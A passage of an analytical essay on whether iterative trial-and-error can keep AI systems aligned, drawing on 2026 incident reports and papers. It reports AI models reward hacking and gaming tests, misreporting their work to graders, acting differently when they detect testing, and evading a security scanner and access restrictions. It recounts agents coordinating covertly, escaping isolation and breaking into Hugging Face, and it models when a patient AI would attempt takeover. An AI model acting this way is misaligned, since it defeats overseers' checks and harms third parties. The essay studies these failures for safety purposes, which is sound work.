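The advice set achieved this with one twenty-eighth as much text as the set in the row above it, although its conversations looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on it also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour, where training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. As with a penalized detector, the correction had made the test less informative without fixing the wider problem.

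What a model learns from a correction also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on different documents about the values they should have. They then received identical alignment training but ended up with different values. Developers therefore can't judge from the examples in a correction alone how far its effects will extend.

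The range of failures to correct also keeps growing. A year after the blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in the newest models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. A company that had tested only for blackmail would have missed them, though they aren't evidence that the blackmail repair failed.

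### A plan for catching and correcting

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes trial and error an explicit plan. It assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given training method will work. It proposes that developers instead train a model as well as they can and examine it repeatedly with many largely independent methods, such as reading its activations or trying to provoke bad behaviour.

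When one of these checks turns up a warning sign, developers look for its approximate cause, for example by searching the training records or testing several checkpoints. They then go back as far as necessary, change the training and try again. Once a model passes, they release it and keep monitoring it, and they look for a cause again if a serious warning appears. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans.

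The essay's early example is Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions hacked programming tasks, and changes to later training reduced the hacking but did not end it. Anthropic released the model anyway and acknowledged that its remaining shortcuts could make it frustrating to use.

Anthropic also describes the plan's main weakness, which is that repeated attempts select for models that the checks can't catch. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned one passes every check. If aligned models always pass and developers try until one does, the chance that they release a misaligned model is

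(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m).

With m = 5%, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt is aligned | Average number of attempts | Chance that the released model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 1% | 16.8 | 83% |

The same checks deserve much less trust if alignment is hard, and a long series of failed attempts is a sign that it is. Six independent checks that each miss 30% of misaligned models would lower the 83% to about 7%, but they wouldn't lower it that far if 5% of misaligned models had a feature that defeats all six. The formula also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect m, but m can rise when developers adjust the training in response to the checks, as it did for Wong and colleagues' monitors.

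Anthropic thinks developers with an excellent set of checks might run the loop safely thousands of times, while those with only two or three checks could fail after a handful of attempts. It proposes having researchers try to build misaligned models that get past the checks, and says that if they fail, this would be only weak evidence of safety. It also limits the plan to systems of roughly human ability, because a system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways around the checks that no human tester could.

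### One complete cycle at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real correction from start to finish. In the first half of 2026, the company gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, the user had told the model to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results. In another, a security scanner stopped the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised its actions to evade the scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour, partly because each action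 could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It reports that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also found that its models followed instructions less reliably as sessions got longer, so it trained the model to remember those instructions, which is the repair that comes closest to addressing a cause. It added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it, and made sessions easier for users to inspect.

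Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replay shows that the safeguards could recognize known kinds of failure in realistic conditions, which the old tests had not done.

Replaying situations where the model misbehaved gives much less information about how often the safeguards work. The model doesn't repeat the same action every time, and OpenAI could not reconstruct the original situations perfectly. Suppose OpenAI replays 20 situations and the model misbehaves again in six. Even if the monitor catches all six, its true success rate could be as low as 61% (at that rate, it would still catch all six about one time in twenty). OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed. A fall in misbehaviour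 would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose situations where the model had already misbehaved, and some second attempts would have gone better without any repair.

The replay also could not show what the model would do next. In Arbital's terms, it tested the new safeguards on the old options. Low severity does not always mean that the model was careful, either. One action the safeguards missed was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it did no damage because it timed out first.

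OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This is encouraging, but nobody can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing the number of sessions. The correction also could not take back what the model had published. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries to the same competition.

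### Did repairs carry over to later models?

Developers' reports on successive models offer a broader test. *Reward Hacking* summarizes tests from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave models impossible tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares cheating during training across releases.

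| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, impossible programming problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Hacking, impossible desktop tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Cheating that earned reward in coding training | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12% to 0.44% | Mythos 5.1: 0.06% |
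| False reports about its own work in training | Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |

All six rates fell, so Anthropic's repairs did more than move the problem from one exploit to the next. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that reward hacking has become "substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale", and cites the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both claims can be true, because a model that cheats less often can still do more harm when it does cheat, and the rates in the table don't measure severity.

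The lowest rates of rewarded cheating also don't mean that models have stopped trying to cheat. In training environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, all of them tried to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. The low rates are therefore probably partly due to environments that make cheating harder, and a model could behave differently where cheating is easier.

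A repair can look complete on old tasks, as the figures for misused login details show. On a fixed set of older environments, Anthropic's classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes.

In some training environments where the model operated a desktop computer, it reached a login screen without a password and was rewarded if it got in anyway. This hacking carried over very easily to new tasks. When Anthropic tested its models on desktop tasks that had not shown this flaw in training, all of them tried to guess passwords at every login screen. On new tests for other hacks that the desktop training had rewarded, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time.

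Anthropic audited all the desktop environments and found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it easy. It temporarily removed these from future training and added others that discourage hacking. It had checked the environments before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks that newer models could. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these hacks when given more computing time and suitable instructions, so developers can find more of them in advance than they did before.

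Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, looked better still in tentative outside tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports almost no cheating in most of one benchmark's environments and an average rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In a separate environment with an obvious shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time and Fable 5.1 57%. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark, the rates fell to 7% and 53%. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

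Anthropic's own audit is further evidence of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has said little about how much this changed the results, or in which direction.

peralice nearly missed some of the cheating that remained. The automatic grader had flagged several of Fable 5.2's solutions, and its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. In fact, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code.

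## Whether the warning comes in time

Even a correct repair cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Whether developers make it in time depends on how fast optimization pressure rises and how long they take to notice a fault, understand it and remove its cause.

Suppose a system's fault starts small and grows smoothly as the pressure rises, first appearing at a level P and causing serious harm at 4P. Suppose also that developers need six months to detect and repair it. If the pressure doubles every four months, they have eight months and finish with two months to spare. If the pressure doubles every two months, they have only four months, and the harm comes two months before the repair.

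Write T for the doubling time, k for the pressure at which serious harm occurs divided by the pressure at the first sign, and L for the time developers need. They succeed if

L < T · log₂ k.

With L = 6 months and k = 4, the doubling time has to be longer than three months for the warning to come in time. Halving the pressure at which the precursor appears adds only one doubling, for a total of three. With a doubling time of two months, that would give developers exactly the six months they need, with no margin.

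The calculation assumes the pressure rises continuously, but developers usually finish one model and then build a stronger one. The table varies the size of the step from one model to the next while keeping average growth at one doubling every four months. It assumes P is equally likely to fall anywhere between two models on a logarithmic scale.

| Each model's pressure, compared with the last | Time between models | Chance that a model shows the fault before one does serious harm | Warning time if one does |
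|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 100% | 8 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 100% | 8 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 67% | 12 months |
| 16 times | 16 months | 50% | 16 months |

The average warning is eight months in every row. But with sixteenfold steps, developers get no warning half the time, because one model is below P and the next is above 4P.

### Gradual by which measure?

The sixteenfold model also passes through every level between P and 4P during training. If developers test it often enough along the way, they may see the fault appear, but perhaps only a day or two before it becomes dangerous. Progress that is gradual in training steps can therefore still be sudden in calendar time. Google DeepMind's safety paper relies on progress being gradual relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but those inputs can themselves grow very fast.

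Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true jump from a very steep slope. On a slope there are always systems in between, such as one that tries to deceive people but does it badly. Kulveit imagines developers testing a model on deception tasks throughout its training. No single training step would take it from hopeless at deception to deadly, so they could see its deception improving faster and stop. Kulveit adds that some apparent jumps shrink when researchers plot progress against learning effort instead of dates, as with DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

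One commenter tested this idea with a deliberately unrealistic case. Somebody runs a new learning algorithm, which reaches the level of a preschool child in 24 hours and becomes superintelligent in the next 24. Kulveit replied that continuity still helps, because the developer chooses whether to continue past roughly human level and could have monitoring in place, possibly because of an earlier small disaster. Another commenter asked how the developer would recognize that level if the system had a reason to fake a plateau.

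Kulveit is right that a steep slope leaves developers the option of stopping, which a true jump doesn't. In the two-day case, though, L has to be a matter of hours. That requires automatic tests, someone with the authority to stop the run at once, and a system that doesn't deliberately fail the tests. The commenter also doubted that a year or two would be much better, because the hard problems would take longer than that to solve and competition would rule out a pause.

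### When no single mistake matters much

Christiano describes a condition under which continued correction can be enough. He calls a situation "low-stakes" if any small set of decisions matters little. The outcome then depends on the system's average behaviour over a long period, and developers can collect new data and retrain the system long before that period ends.

Suppose an AI system handles 2,000 refund requests a day, and no mistake can cost more than £20. If 10% of its decisions start going wrong and staff take five days to notice and retrain it, the company loses at most 2,000 × 5 × 0.1 × £20 = £20,000. It can correct later faults the same way. Staff still have to recognize a wrong refund, and the retraining has to work, but the company doesn't have to get everything right before the first failure.

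This calculation is no help if the same system also answers calls about gas leaks, because one bad decision could kill somebody. The stakes depend on what a system can access as well as on its assigned task. If the refund program finds a way to send money to any bank account, the £20 limit no longer applies, and developers who still rely on it will underestimate the danger.

### From failures people survive to one they would not

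Yudkowsky worries about the first critical try because developers can learn only from failures they survive. If AI systems keep getting more capable, one will eventually be able to cause a disaster that nobody can undo. Whatever developers have learned by then has to work on that system the first time, even if progress up to that point was gradual.

A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* makes a point much like Arbital's that a stronger system has more options. Today's model may be only infinitesimally more capable than yesterday's and still be the first that could kill everyone, and developers can't safely give it that option in a test. The commenter allows that an extremely good simulation might get around this, but thinks it would be hard to build.

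Whether such a system gives a warning first may depend on how patient it is. Suppose a system gains 100 points from taking over, loses 10 if it tries and fails, and gets zero if it doesn't try. It will try once its chance of success is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If its abilities grow smoothly, its first attempt will probably fail, and developers will get a warning they survive. Now suppose it loses 900 points if it fails, because it would lose the chance to wait for a better moment. It will then behave well until its chance of success is above 90%, and its first attempt will probably succeed.

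Kulveit answered the commenter that the aim should be a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The commenter replied that this would take defences against many threats, including engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, and tricking people into nuclear war. Defenders would also have to obey laws and work with AI systems they don't fully trust, while an AI outside human control would face neither constraint. The threats overlap, so one defence could cover several, but a single gap could still be enough for an AI to kill everyone.

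#### Can weaker systems help?

The first of the gradualists' two replies is that a new situation can resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter, as when engineers build a machine that works in a place where they never tested it. Researchers can learn something about a future model by studying which safety methods keep working across earlier ones. Such studies provide reasonable evidence about faults that any model would show, but weak evidence about a system that would misbehave only if it expected to win.

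The other reply is that moderately capable systems can help with the work. Kulveit describes a form of this called bootstrapping, in which people align a system about as capable as themselves and then try to preserve its alignment as they train its successors. Such help shortens L, but the same systems can also speed up the research that raises the pressure.

Suppose the six months of detection and repair consist of four months of research and two months in which people decide what to do. AI systems then make both safety and capabilities research three times as fast. The time before serious harm falls from eight months to about 2.7, while the time needed for detection and repair falls only from six months to about 3.3. Developers who would have finished in time without AI help now finish about three weeks too late, because people still take two months to decide.

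Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether very careful trial and error could work under favourable conditions. It starts with an AI comparable to a thousand fast, brilliant people. It usually behaves as if it were corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. People control how many copies run and can read its reasoning, and specialists examine its internal workings. Wentworth is sure that developers can't make such a system fully corrigible with methods like today's. Harms also expects developers to fail, but doesn't think anyone can know that in advance.

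Harms estimates a 25% chance that a jump in capability causes disaster, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility really is. Treating these as independent gives

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

as the chance of success. Harms presents this as thinking aloud, and the answer depends heavily on independence. Without that assumption, the same three estimates allow any chance of success from 0% to 30%.

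A commenter objected that training can reward an AI for *sounding* as if it has searched its own mind for problems, but not directly for doing so. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student might cheat on one test, but harder questions, essays and work done without the teacher in the room all add evidence of real understanding. The commenter thought such indirect measurements usually mislead people in practice, because people misunderstand how the measurements relate to what they want to know. In that case, more time for testing would help much less than the formula with L and T implies.

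### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access and meant them to work separately. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

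OpenAI's technical report describes a long series of earlier signs. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the service as a message board.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, a team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access |
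| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working | Staff found the intrusion, then rebuilt the service and blocked the known route |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Cybersecurity tests had resumed the day before |
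| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated an alert and connected it with Hugging Face |

The agents had therefore started small, and somebody at OpenAI had seen the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. Like the patches in Arbital's story, the July repair blocked the route the agents had used, and they found another less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online. The staff who answered the June alert had found the first message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance. Anderson is therefore not quite right to say, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it.

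OpenAI also found warning signs in the training records. During one run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no permission to use, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Many ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible, which added to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

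#### What the independent investigators found

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, although they recognized that it was outside their task.

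OpenAI first said that the models were trying to steal test solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had the flag but believed the program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The message board also let the agents do more together than any one of them probably could have alone. Some risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others. This matters for the first condition because the pressure rose sharply within a few days without any new model. Anderson argues that such failures are correlated, so when one copy of a model goes wrong, many others in the same situation may too. Developers who measure only a single agent's abilities would miss this kind of sudden rise.

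Some of the behaviour was reassuring. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and where METR saw them trying to falsify records, the attempts were aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. They behaved more like the impatient system in the takeover example than the patient one. But the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI also redacted some details of how the main model had been trained and used.

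#### The harm and the response

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of its systems to having administrator access across several. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also used customer accounts at other services, and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies can replace credentials and rebuild servers, but they can't be sure of getting copied data back.

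The evaluation looked low-stakes because OpenAI had isolated it. Once the agents got out, their decisions affected people who had no part in the test.

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in, OpenAI published its account of pausing and repairing a long-running model. The break-in mainly involved an internal research model, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI doesn't say this was the same model. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in a day later, it said it had left the new safeguards off in this evaluation to measure the models' full hacking ability. The break-in is therefore not evidence that those safeguards fail when they are on.

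OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot". The company locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now isolates risky tests more strictly and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

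OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which would have been fast enough. But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and in June an alert had reached staff two weeks before the break-in without stopping the test. The new rule for pausing may therefore matter more than the earlier alert.

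To the gradualist, the Hugging Face attack is a serious failure that the world survived and that led a major developer to slow down, although the correction came too late for Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, is less reassuring. Its subtitle calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Slowing the steps

If developers can't shorten L enough, they can try to lengthen T. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would make the leading AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A law covering all the leading companies would partly answer the objection that competition makes pausing impossible, though it would not bind companies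 in other countries.

In the example where the pressure doubles every two months, developers have four months and need six. If a single wait stopped the pressure from rising, 60 days would be just enough and 90 days would leave a month to spare. But Amodei's wait would restrict only one use of a new model. If researchers kept improving the next model by other means, the pressure would continue to rise, and developers would gain much less than 60 days.

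Anthropic's own delay suggests how large that difference can be. Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks later than planned, while smaller-scale research continued. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of a six-week delay. The estimate does not cover Amodei's proposed wait, which would apply to more companies and restrict a different activity, but it is a reason not to count each day of delay as a full day of extra warning.

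A delay also helps only if developers use it to look for faults and act on what they find. OpenAI had about 46 days between the forbidden internet access in late May and the break-in. Another month might have made no difference if nobody had recognized that the signs were connected.
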